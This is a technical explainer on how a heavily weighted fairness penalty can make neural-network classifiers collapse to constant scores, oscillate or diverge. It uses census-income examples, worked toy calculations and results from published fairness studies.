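# Training instability when a fairness penalty outweighs the accuracy loss in neural networks

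## What is a fairness penalty, and when does it dominate training?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to help make decisions about people, and a classifier that learns from past records can favour one group over another even when nobody intended it. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, sort the technical remedies by when they act: on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model's output. A fairness penalty acts on the training. The developer multiplies a measure of how differently the model treats groups by a number, the penalty weight λ, and adds the result to the quantity that training minimises.

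A moderate λ usually narrows the difference between groups and slightly lowers accuracy, but a large λ can cause training to fail.

### The penalised objective

Much of the research uses the Adult dataset, which holds records of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the two groups here are men and women. *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), reports counts showing that about one person in four earns more than $50,000 and that there are about twice as many men as women.

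A neural network for this task takes in facts such as age, education and occupation and returns a score $h(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the person is a high earner. Comparing the score with a threshold, usually 0.5, gives a yes/no decision. The classification loss is the cross-entropy

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log h(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-h(x_i))\big],$$

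where θ stands for all the network's adjustable parameters and $y_i$ is 1 for a high earner and 0 otherwise. Confident mistakes cost the most: a score of 0.01 for a high earner contributes 4.6 to the sum, a score of 0.9 only 0.1. A network that gives everyone 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that gives everyone 0.25, roughly the overall share of high earners, has a loss of about 0.56, the base-rate loss for this dataset.

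Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and each step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L$, where η is the step size. To save time, each step computes the gradient on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 1,024 people and a step size of 0.01 on the Adult dataset.

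A fairness penalty $R(\theta)$ changes the objective to

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta),$$

and each step becomes $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\nabla L + \lambda\nabla R)$. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, a software library of such penalties, point out what happens in the limit. If the penalty is zero only for models that meet the fairness criterion exactly, then letting λ go to infinity amounts to minimising the classification loss among those models alone.

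### Criteria for equal treatment

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, $Y$ for the true label and $A$ for the group. Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

On Adult, this means predicting a high income for the same share of women as of men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that this rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups really do differ in outcome. They proposed equalized odds, which requires independence only among people with the same true label:

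$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

The case $y=1$ equalises true positive rates, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. The case $y=0$ equalises false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first. A perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity, but Hardt and his co-authors note that a predictor that gives everyone the same answer does too. This constant predictor also satisfies demographic parity, so a useless model can meet all three criteria.

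None of these rates can serve directly as a penalty. A decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold, so a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decision. The rates are therefore piecewise constant, and Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this makes gradient methods unsuitable for them. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

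Penalties use the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions because scores vary smoothly, but equal average scores don't guarantee equal rates of positive decisions. Suppose every woman scores 0.4, while half the men score 0.1 and half score 0.7. Both groups average 0.4, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model classifies half the men and none of the women as positive.

### The main kinds of penalty

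The simplest penalty compares average scores. With $m_a$ for the average score in group $a$ and $d = m_1 - m_0$, it is

$$R = |d| \quad\text{or}\quad R = d^2.$$

Averaging over only the actual high earners gives the equal-opportunity version, and adding the same term for everyone else gives equalized odds. The absolute and squared penalties have different gradients. The gradient of $|d|$ is $\pm\nabla d$, which is as strong for a tiny gap as for a wide one, whereas the gradient of $d^2$ is $2d\,\nabla d$, which fades as the gap closes. Buyl and his co-authors divide each group's deviation by the overall rate, so that a network cannot shrink the penalty just by lowering everybody's scores in proportion. They also found that penalties of this family give little information about whose score should change. The gradient pushes all the scores in one group down and all those in the other up.

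A second family compares how well the model fits each group, through the average classification losses $L_0$ and $L_1$ of the two groups:

$$R = |L_1 - L_0|.$$

Kliachkin and colleagues use differences of this type as training constraints rather than penalties. They use the loss because, unlike the rates, it is continuous.

Other penalties measure statistical dependence between score and group. The plainest is the squared covariance, which *FairITR* (2026), a method for fair rules that assign treatments to individuals, builds on the identity

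$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,A) = P(A=1)\,P(A=0)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Zero covariance leaves room for subtler dependence, as in the example of the women at 0.4. Stronger measures include the mutual information,

$$I(\hat{Y};A) = \sum_{\hat{y},a} p(\hat{y},a)\log\frac{p(\hat{y},a)}{p(\hat{y})\,p(a)},$$

and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), $\frac{1}{N^2}\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$. In the latter, $K$ and $L$ are tables of pairwise similarity, between people's scores and between their group labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages.

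Finally, an adversary, a second network $g_\phi$ with parameters φ, can try to guess the group from the score. The penalty is its cross-entropy with the sign reversed:

$$R = -\min_\phi\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[a_i\log g_\phi(h(x_i)) + (1-a_i)\log(1-g_\phi(h(x_i)))\big]\Big).$$

The better the adversary guesses, the larger the penalty, and the two networks train against each other.

### Why practitioners raise λ

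Developers raise λ because doing so usually works. In tests across many datasets, Han and colleagues found that larger weights generally gave smaller gaps, except with adversarial methods. The initial gap can also be large. Without a penalty, their networks on Adult reached 85.4% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 16.7 percentage points, and one sex received positive predictions at only about a third of the other's rate. Under the "80% rule" of US discrimination law, which Hardt and colleagues describe, that ratio should be at least 0.8. Developers can't tell from the value of λ which ratio it will produce, so the natural course is to keep increasing it until the measured gap is small enough, or to let an update rule do so automatically, as *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) does for emotion recognition in speech.

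### Why the value of λ says little

A weight of 1 can be negligible for one penalty and overwhelming for another. Liu and colleagues searched weights from 0.5 to 4 for the gap in average scores, from 0.1 to 1,000 for HSIC, and from one millionth to 150 for their own penalty, which measures the difference between the two groups' score distributions. The effect of a weight also depends on the data. In *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, Zhong and Tandon (2023) varied λ from 0 to 9 on tables of personal records and from 0 to 500 on photographs of faces.

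The covariance identity shows how such differences arise. On Adult, the two sexes make up about 32% and 68% of the data, so the squared covariance is 0.048 times the squared gap, and a penalty on the squared covariance needs λ = 21 to match a penalty on the squared gap with λ = 1. With the same network and formula, the matching weight is 128 for the dataset's two racial groups, whose sizes are in a ratio of about 1 to 9.

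Even a setting inside the penalty can matter more than λ. Liu and colleagues held the weight fixed on the Adult dataset and changed only the bandwidth, which determines how close two values must be to count as similar. The network reached 85.5% accuracy at a bandwidth of 10 but only 24.8% at a bandwidth of 1. A model that predicted high income for everyone would also score 24.8%, because that is the share of high earners in the data. Although the network's decisions were useless at a bandwidth of 1, its scores kept much of their ordering, and a randomly chosen high earner still outscored a randomly chosen low earner about 85% of the time. The paper therefore goes too far in describing it as a nearly random classifier.

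What moves the parameters is λ multiplied by the penalty's gradient. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) makes this exact for a simple case, in which the classification loss is strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least μ). At the penalised optimum $\theta_\lambda$ the two gradients cancel, so $\|\nabla L\| = \lambda\|\nabla R\|$. Strong convexity makes $\|\nabla L\|$ at least μ times the distance from the unpenalised optimum $\theta_0$. Hence

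$$\|\theta_\lambda - \theta_0\| \le \frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,\|\nabla R(\theta_\lambda)\|.$$

Neural networks are not convex and have no such guarantee, but the product of weight and gradient is still what enters each step. The useful measure of dominance is therefore the gradient ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda\,\|\nabla R\|}{\|\nabla L\|}.$$

Its meaning comes out of a short calculation. If φ is now the angle between the two gradients, a small step changes the classification loss by approximately

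$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2\,(1 + \rho\cos\varphi).$$

When ρ is below 1, the bracket is positive whatever the angle between the gradients, so a small enough step always reduces the classification loss. When ρ is above 1, the step increases that loss if the gradients oppose each other strongly enough. The penalty dominates when ρ is well above 1, because the step then points in nearly the same direction as a step on the penalty alone.

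Other work adjusts the gradients directly. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other gradient, and *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) treats rebalancing two losses as essentially an operation on their gradients. Outside fairness, *Keeping Score* (2026) adds a second loss to cross-entropy and sets its weight for each batch to the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, which holds ρ at exactly 1.

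### A worked example

Take a toy version of the census task in which the model knows one thing about each person: whether they work long hours. Men are two thirds of the data. Of the men, 60% work long hours, and of the women, 30%, so half of all people do. Among those who work long hours 40% are high earners, and among the rest 10%. The model has one parameter for each kind of worker and turns it into a score with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Call the scores $h_1$ for long hours and $h_0$ for the rest. Then $d = 0.3(h_1 - h_0)$, and

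$$\nabla L = \big(\tfrac12(h_1-0.4),\ \tfrac12(h_0-0.1)\big), \qquad \nabla d = 0.3\,\big(h_1(1-h_1),\ -h_0(1-h_0)\big).$$

Both scores start at 0.5, and the model trains on all the data at once, with no penalty and a step size of 4. After one step the scores are 0.45 and 0.31. The classification gradient is (0.025, 0.105), with size 0.108, and the gradient of the gap is (0.074, −0.064), with size 0.098. If the absolute-gap penalty were switched on at this point with λ = 1, the ratio of the penalty gradient's size to the classification gradient's would be 0.098/0.108, or 0.91. The table shows the same calculation through the run, with λ = 1.

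| Steps taken | Classification loss | Gap in average scores | Size of ∇L | Ratio, absolute gap | Ratio, squared gap | Ratio, squared covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.042 | 0.108 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.499 | 0.090 | 0.0008 | 95 | 17 | 0.84 |

Between the fifth and twentieth steps, the classification loss falls by only 0.005, but the ratio for the absolute gap climbs from 3.6 to 95. The penalty's gradient hardly changes, while the classification gradient shrinks almost thirtyfold because the model has learned nearly all it can. With the absolute-gap penalty added, a small update would still reduce the classification loss after one step of training but would increase it after five. By the end, the ratios for three penalties on the same gap with the same λ differ by a factor of more than 100.

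In a real network the ratio climbs more gently, because random mini-batch sampling keeps the classification gradient from shrinking as much. Applying the penalty from the first step also changes the path that training takes. With a smooth penalty, the parameters can settle only where the two gradients cancel, so the ratio there is 1. The absolute gap, by contrast, has a kink at zero, where its gradient changes direction without shrinking.

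### Four outcomes

In the benign case, training settles with a narrower gap between groups and somewhat lower accuracy. Using the absolute gap in average scores as the penalty on the Adult dataset, Liu and colleagues cut the demographic parity gap from 16.5 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%, averaged over ten runs. Stable training does not make the result fair by every criterion, and in the same runs the gap in true positive rates grew from 8.4 points to 20.2.

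In a collapse, training also settles, but on a model that gives nearly every input the same score. The fairness gap is small because the model has learned little, and the classification loss is close to the base-rate loss.

Oscillation means that the loss, the fairness gap or the penalty weight keeps swinging. Some unsteadiness is normal. Han and colleagues found that fairness measures varied much more between training runs than accuracy did, on both tabular and image data. Divergence means that the loss or the parameters grow without bound, often until the numbers overflow.

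Published comparisons can hide how often training fails. Buyl and colleagues, for instance, omitted failed runs, those that were far worse at ranking people than the rest, from their main results plot.

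## Why can a heavily penalised network end up giving everyone the same score?

A network that gives everyone the same score treats the groups alike by most of the measures that fairness penalties use, but it cannot tell people apart. A large penalty weight λ can produce this result in two ways. The constant score may minimise the penalised objective, in which case better training will not help, or there may be a better model that training has failed to reach.

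### A constant score has no penalty

Suppose $h(x)=c$ for everyone. Then $m_0=m_1=c$, so the absolute gap and the squared gap are both zero. The gaps for equal opportunity and equalized odds are also zero, because the averages over people with a given true label all equal $c$. A constant has zero covariance and zero mutual information with group membership. HSIC is zero too, because every entry of the similarity table $K$ is the same and subtracting the averages leaves only zeros. An adversary that receives a constant can do no better than predict from the overall group shares, so the adversarial penalty is at its minimum.

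All of this holds for every $c$, so the classification loss alone settles which constant is best. The answer is the overall share of positive labels, $p$, and the result is the base-rate loss

$$L_b = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A classifier that decides at random also avoids the fairness penalty. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019) point out in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers Using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* that it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds with an accuracy of about 50%.

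Penalties that compare how well the model fits each group are fussier about the constant. If $p_a$ is the share of positive labels in group $a$, a constant score gives

$$L_1-L_0=(p_1-p_0)\,\ln\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

When everyone gets the same score $c$, groups with different base rates have equal average losses only at $c=0.5$. There, each person's loss is $-\ln 0.5=\ln 2$, or about 0.693, whatever their label. A penalty on the accuracy gap behaves the same way if it computes accuracy from scores, counting a score of $h$ as $h$ correct for a positive case and $1-h$ correct for a negative one. The average accuracy in group $a$ is then $1-c+p_a(2c-1)$, where $p_a$ is the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates again match only at $c=0.5$. Training starts near this point because a freshly initialised network tends to score everyone near 0.5.

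### When is collapse the true optimum?

Take a penalty that is zero for every constant, and compare the base-rate model with some other model that has loss $L$ and penalty $R>0$. The other model has the lower objective when $L+\lambda R<L_b$, that is, when

$$\lambda<\frac{L_b-L}{R}.$$

The right-hand side is the largest weight at which that model does at least as well as the constant on the combined loss. The critical weight, λ*, is the highest value of the right-hand side over all the models a network can represent. Above λ*, the constant is the true optimum, but a network that collapses below λ* has failed to find a better model. If any informative model has a penalty of exactly zero, λ* is infinite and no weight makes collapse optimal.

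In the toy census task, where the only input is whether a person works long hours, giving everyone the same score becomes optimal when the penalty weight λ reaches 4/3, with the absolute gap as the penalty. The best unpenalised model gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, with a loss of 0.499 and a gap of 0.09. Giving everyone the base rate, 0.25, produces a loss of 0.562 and no gap, so the unpenalised model does better only for λ below 0.063/0.09, or 0.70. Less extreme scores still beat the constant score at somewhat higher weights. The best scores are 0.28 and 0.19 at λ = 1, and both are 0.25 from λ = 4/3 onwards.

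If the penalty is the squared gap, the two scores never become exactly equal. A departure of size ε from the constant score lowers the accuracy loss in proportion to ε but raises the penalty only in proportion to ε², so a small enough departure always reduces their total. In practice the scores can still be nearly equal. At λ = 100, the best scores are 0.26 and 0.24.

Collapse is optimal in the toy task because equal averages force equal scores. Add a second fact that predicts income and is equally common among men and women, and a model that uses only this fact has no penalty at all. For the absolute gap in average scores, the constant can be the exact optimum of a fully flexible model only if some number κ satisfies

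$$P(Y=1\mid x)-p=\kappa\,\big(P(A=1\mid x)-P(A=1)\big)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

We can write the gap as an average of $h(x)$ weighted by $P(A=1\mid x)-P(A=1)$. When everyone has the same score, the penalty pulls each person's score in proportion to that weight, while the classification loss pulls it in proportion to $P(Y=1\mid x)-p$. The two pulls can cancel for everyone only if these quantities are proportional to each other, so the inputs must predict the label exactly to the extent that they predict the group.

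Real data rarely satisfy this condition exactly, but they can come close. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (2019) argues that when group and label are highly correlated, random labels are the only way to satisfy demographic parity, although this is strictly true only when the two coincide. The paper's logistic regression has an extra input, either noise or a constant, so that it can produce such labels. As group and label became more correlated, training put more weight on the extra input.

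The best-documented case of a constant score being the optimum comes from Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*. They fitted linear and logistic models to six datasets, including Adult, and as they raised the penalty weight λ, the models converged to the best constant prediction on all six. Failed training is an unlikely explanation because their objectives are convex and so have no local minima worse than the global one. On four of the datasets, accuracy fell at a fairly steady rate as their individual-fairness penalty shrank. On the other two, which concern reoffending and credit-card default, much of the fairness improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy up to a threshold, after which accuracy fell sharply.

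However, the group penalty used by Berk and colleagues would not normally drive such a model to a constant on its own. It is the square of a single linear function of the model's coefficients, so it is zero for a whole family of informative models as well as for constants. They also penalised the size of the coefficients, and the strength of this second penalty, selected by cross-validation, grew with λ, which would also flatten the scores.

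The outcome at large λ depends on which models incur little or no penalty. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) describes how, for demographic parity, the best decisions become more like those the penalty alone would select as λ grows. But giving everyone the same score is seldom the only way to keep the penalty low. A perfect predictor has no gap between groups in losses or error rates, and *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) argues that a network that has overfitted its training data already has an extremely low penalty on that data.

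### A collapse on census data from Oklahoma

Kliachkin and colleagues published a sweep over λ from no penalty to near-collapse. They used 17,917 records from the American Community Survey in Oklahoma to train a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The network had nine input features, with race removed, and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The groups were white people, of whom 30.8% were high earners, and non-white people, of whom 20.7% were. The training loss was cross-entropy plus a penalty from the fairret library that discourages differences in accuracy between the groups.

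The experiment used five 30-second training runs on a laptop for each penalty weight, with a step size of 0.05, and averaged the last 20 saved states. The loss started at about 0.7. The violation in the table is how far the gap between the two groups' losses exceeded a tolerance of 0.005.

| λ | Validation loss | Standard deviation | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
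| 2 | 0.421 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

A penalty weight (λ) of 1 halved the violation without making predictions worse, but a weight of 4 removed nearly all the benefit of training. A model that ignores every input and gives everyone the base rate would have a loss of at most 0.617, because the overall share of high earners cannot exceed 30.8%. At λ = 4 the network did worse than that. Its loss is almost exactly what a score of 0.48 for everyone would produce, which suggests that it had barely moved from its starting point.

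The collapse appears to have been a failure of optimisation, because the λ = 1 model would probably have had a lower objective at λ = 4 than the network trained at that weight. The λ = 1 model had a loss of 0.406 and a gap in losses of at most about 0.015. If its penalty were of that size, its objective at λ = 4 would be at most 0.466. The network trained at λ = 4 had an objective of at least 0.676, since a penalty on a difference cannot be negative. On the same assumption, the λ = 1 model would beat the base-rate model at any weight up to somewhere between 7 and 14, depending on the exact base rate.

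The evidence is only suggestive, because the reported violation measures a gap in losses, while the penalty measures a gap in accuracies. The conclusion would reverse if the λ = 1 model's penalty were above (0.676 − 0.406)/4, or 0.068. On the simplest formula, that is an accuracy gap of about seven percentage points, which is large but not absurd. A 30-second run is also too short to show whether a network is stuck or just slow. When Kliachkin and colleagues doubled the step size at λ = 3, the loss fell from 0.539 to 0.523, a change of less than one standard deviation. However, one of their constrained algorithms reached a loss of 0.445 with a violation of 0.007 in the same time. This is evidence for a failure, because it shows that low loss and a small gap were compatible.

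One plausible explanation is that the network gets stuck near its starting point, where everyone scores about 0.5 and the penalty is already close to zero. The patterns that are easiest to learn tend to differ between groups, so the first useful training steps open a gap between the groups' scores, and a heavy penalty reverses those steps. The network can still improve by learning patterns that don't affect the gap, but these may give a weaker signal. Sampling noise in small batches can make the problem worse.

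The scores partially collapsed at λ = 3, the weight Kliachkin and colleagues chose for their main comparison. Without a penalty, non-white people received low scores much more often than white people did. With the penalty, both groups' scores clustered around the middle of the range, which Kliachkin and colleagues interpret in their appendix as evidence that the loss was poorly minimised.

Accuracy on the test data was 78.9% with the penalty and 79.1% without it, and the groups' rates of positive decisions stayed nearly as far apart as before. This can happen because replacing each score $h$ with $0.5+s(h-0.5)$, where $s$ is between 0 and 1, moves no score across the 0.5 threshold. Every decision stays the same, but any gap in score-based accuracy shrinks by the factor $s$. A network can therefore reduce such a penalty without treating anyone differently by making all its scores less confident,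 which changes the cross-entropy but not the accuracy.

### Five marital groups in Virginia

In a second experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues used records from Virginia and divided people into five groups by marital status. This time the penalty was the sum of the absolute differences between each group's loss and the average of the five group losses. Each run lasted 60 seconds. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the validation loss rose from 0.432 to 0.475, 0.512 and 0.550, while the worst group's excess over a tolerance of 0.05 fell from 0.075 to 0.030, 0.001 and zero.

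Here the loss rises steadily, with no sudden jump. The formula is also known, so we can check more firmly whether predicting 0.5 for everyone would have given a lower objective. At λ = 0.4, no group's loss was on average more than about 0.051 from the mean. Because the five groups' deviations cancel out, their absolute values can add up to at most 0.204. Even at a weight of 0.5, that model's objective would be at most 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.204 = 0.614, well below the 0.693 from a constant 0.5. The constant was therefore not the better solution, and the network did not end up there. The rising loss looks like an ordinary trade-off for narrower gaps, although increasing the weight by only a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.5, raises the loss by another 0.038.

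### Heavy weights that cost little

Some networks stay accurate under a heavy penalty. Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021), in *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 on the Adult dataset. Their penalty is $(1-r)^k$, where $r$ is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, computed from scores. With $k=4$ and a weight of 0.84, accuracy was 83%, compared with 85% without a penalty, and the ratio of positive rates rose from 34% to almost 100%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been about 75% accurate.

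The shape of the penalty probably helped. Its slope with respect to $r$ has size $4(1-r)^3$, which is 1.15 at a ratio of 0.34 and only 0.004 at a ratio of 0.9. The penalty therefore has a strong effect while the groups are far apart, but almost none before it can give everyone the same score. Jain and colleagues picked this setting from a grid search, so the result shows that a solution with little loss of accuracy exists, but it is weaker evidence of how often training finds one.

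Liu and colleagues found solutions that lose similarly little accuracy on census income data, using a plain penalty on the gap in average scores. For men and women, the demographic parity gap fell from 10.3 points to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. For racial groups, the gap fell from 10.1 points to 0.6 and accuracy did not fall. If the penalty fell as far as the measured gap, these models make informative predictions and incur almost no penalty, so the critical weight must be high.

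A very large weight may also have little effect. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, penalise the squared difference between each person's score and a weighted average of the scores of similar people. Giving everyone the same score makes this penalty zero as well. When they raised the penalty's weight, λ, to 500, the average difference between similar people's scores on Adult fell by only a quarter, from 0.262 to 0.197. The same weight cut the difference by 68% on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and by 91% and 98% in two regression tasks, which predict salaries and medical charges.

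Risser and colleagues saw classifiers fail at a penalty weight of a few hundred-thousandths. They randomly split images of handwritten digits into two groups, turned one group upside down, and trained a network to separate digits below 5 from the rest. In one version, they also mislabelled 65% of the sevens in the upside-down group. Their penalty measures the distance between the two groups' whole score distributions. Up to λ = 0.00002, it raised the ratio of the groups' positive rates on correctly labelled test images from 0.86 to 0.96 with no overall loss of accuracy. Beyond that weight, the classifiers lost so much predictive power that Risser and colleagues call them useless.

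The critical-weight condition suggests that the collapse came from training rather than from the objective. Because the groups were assigned at random, a network that classified the digits correctly would give both groups nearly the same distribution of scores, and so have almost no penalty. Its predictions would fail to match only about 3% of the training labels. With the squared-error loss that Risser and colleagues used, its loss would be about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for the best constant score. Training at the higher weight did not find such a network, perhaps partly because their method only approximates the penalty's gradient.

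### Penalties that do not favour a constant

A signed difference between groups has no special liking for zero. Such a penalty falls as the favoured group's rate of positive decisions drops relative to the other's, and it keeps falling after the gap has closed. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, take as their starting point a formula for the best classifier under this kind of penalty, which they credit to earlier work. When the classifier may use group membership, the solution amounts to two thresholds on the probability of a positive label. If α is the ordinary threshold and π is the favoured group's share of the population, the thresholds are

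$$\alpha+\lambda(1-\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha-\lambda\pi$$

for the favoured group and the other group respectively. With two groups of equal size and α = 0.5, a weight of 0.4 gives thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3. Beyond λ = 1, everyone in one group receives a positive decision and nobody in the other does. Too much weight reverses the discrimination instead of erasing the scores.

A penalty based on sufficiency would also penalise a constant prediction. Sufficiency, one of three basic criteria that Kliachkin and colleagues describe, requires the true label to be independent of the group among people who receive the same decision. A constant prediction gives everyone the same decision, so it meets this criterion only if the groups have equal base rates. A classifier in Oklahoma that predicted a low income for everyone would violate it, because the prediction would be wrong for 30.8% of white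 people and 20.7% of non-white people.

Penalties on the gap in losses or in accuracy fall in between, since they favour a constant score of 0.5 and penalise a constant score equal to the base rate. This makes their collapses easier to recognise. If a demographic parity penalty makes a network give everyone the same score, the network's loss should settle near the base-rate loss. With a loss-gap penalty, it may be nearer 0.693, as it was for the Oklahoma network under its accuracy penalty.

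## When does a large fixed weight make the loss oscillate or diverge?

A large penalty weight λ can make the loss oscillate or grow until it overflows, rather than converge as it does when the network collapses. Usually this happens because the steps are too long for the curvature of the objective, and shorter steps would fix it. With a few penalties, however, the objective has no minimum, so no step size is short enough to make training converge.

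### The step-size limit

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as a parameter moves. Consider one parameter $w$ and a quadratic objective with curvature $S$ and its minimum at $w^*$. The gradient is $S(w-w^*)$, so a gradient descent step of size η gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(1-\eta S)(w_t-w^*).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta S$. If $S$ is below $1/\eta$, the parameter approaches the minimum from one side. If $S$ is between $1/\eta$ and $2/\eta$, the factor is between $-1$ and $0$, so the parameter jumps across the minimum at every step but still gets closer. If $S$ is above $2/\eta$, the jumps grow exponentially.

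A network has many parameters, and its curvature differs from one direction to another. The largest curvature, known as the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. As Cohen, Damian and colleagues explain in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), gradient descent on a quadratic blows up along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. The Hessian of the penalised objective is $H_L+\lambda H_R$, so its sharpness is at most $S_L+\lambda S_R$, where $S_L$ and $S_R$ are the sharpness of the classification loss and of the penalty. On a convex quadratic, training is therefore stable whenever

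$$\lambda<\frac{2/\eta-S_L}{S_R}.$$

With a loss of ½(w−1)² and a penalty of ½w² weighted by λ, the total has curvature 1 + λ and a minimum at w = 1/(1 + λ). At a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference between w and the minimum by 0.4 when λ = 5, by −0.6 when λ = 15 and by −1.6 when λ = 25. The table shows w starting from 1, the best value without a penalty.

| Steps taken | λ = 5 | λ = 15 | λ = 25 |
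|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.14 | −3.9 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 106 |

The limit is λ = 19. At λ = 25 the objective would overflow 32-bit arithmetic after about 90 steps. Halving the step size to 0.05 changes the factor at λ = 25 from −1.6 to −0.3, and training converges again. A penalty can therefore dominate the gradient without making training unstable if the step size is small enough.

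The squared gap between groups, $d^2$, has a curvature of $2\|\nabla d\|^2$ in its steepest direction when the gap is close to zero. With the step size of 4 used in the toy census task, the limit for stable training is about λ = 33. At λ = 100, gradient descent could settle on the best scores only with a step size below about 1.5.

### How networks behave near the limit

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and training routinely crosses this limit without diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss rose, as the quadratic calculation predicts. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the oscillations shrank. This cycle repeated, and the loss fell over the long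 run.

Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The third derivatives of the loss explain it, because they make a swing along the sharpest direction push the parameters towards lower curvature. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it lacks this mechanism, as *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) points out. For a network, 2/η therefore indicates roughly where swings begin but is a poor guide to whether they end in divergence.

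A network may already be at the limit before a fairness penalty is added. Adding a penalty that contributes curvature in the same direction should then make the loss oscillate immediately, even at a modest λ. The network might recover by moving to a flatter region, where, for a squared-gap penalty, the gap is less sensitive to the parameters. These predictions come from general theory, as the sharpness experiments described here used no fairness penalty.

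Training at the limit also affects some examples more than others. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks. When it reached the limit, they continued one copy at the same step size and another at half that size. The copy that stayed at the limit learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, and typical and ambiguous ones more slowly. With cross-entropy loss, it learned only the mislabelled images faster. The study compared types of image rather than groups of people, but unstable training could itself change the gap between two groups if one group's records were more unusual than the other's.

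### Penalties with a kink

The absolute gap has no curvature on either side of zero, so measuring the sharpness does not reveal that training can oscillate around zero. With the same loss ½(w−1)² and step size 0.1, but with the penalty $|w|$ and λ = 5, the gradient is $w+4$ when $w$ is positive and $w-6$ when it is negative. The minimum is at zero, yet the gradient never becomes small near it. From a start at 1, the parameter goes to 0.5, 0.05, −0.36, 0.28, −0.15 and 0.47, and it keeps jumping between about −0.4 and 0.6 indefinitely. Even if it landed exactly on zero, software that takes the slope of $|w|$ there to be zero would apply only the classification gradient and move it away again.

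The jumps are roughly ηλ in size, about 0.5 here. They don't grow, and halving the step size halves them. This makes a kink less dangerous than too much curvature, but a constant step size will never remove the jumps.

The toy census task shows how large the oscillations can be. With the absolute gap as the penalty and λ = 5, the true optimum gives everyone a score of 0.25. If training starts there, with the men's average slightly above the women's and the step size still 4, the gap after each of the next five steps is −0.091, 0.074, 0.001, −0.029 and 0.067. A developer who stopped after the third step would think the penalty had removed the gap. Without any penalty the gap would have settled at 0.09, so the largest swing is as big as the gap the penalty was meant to remove.

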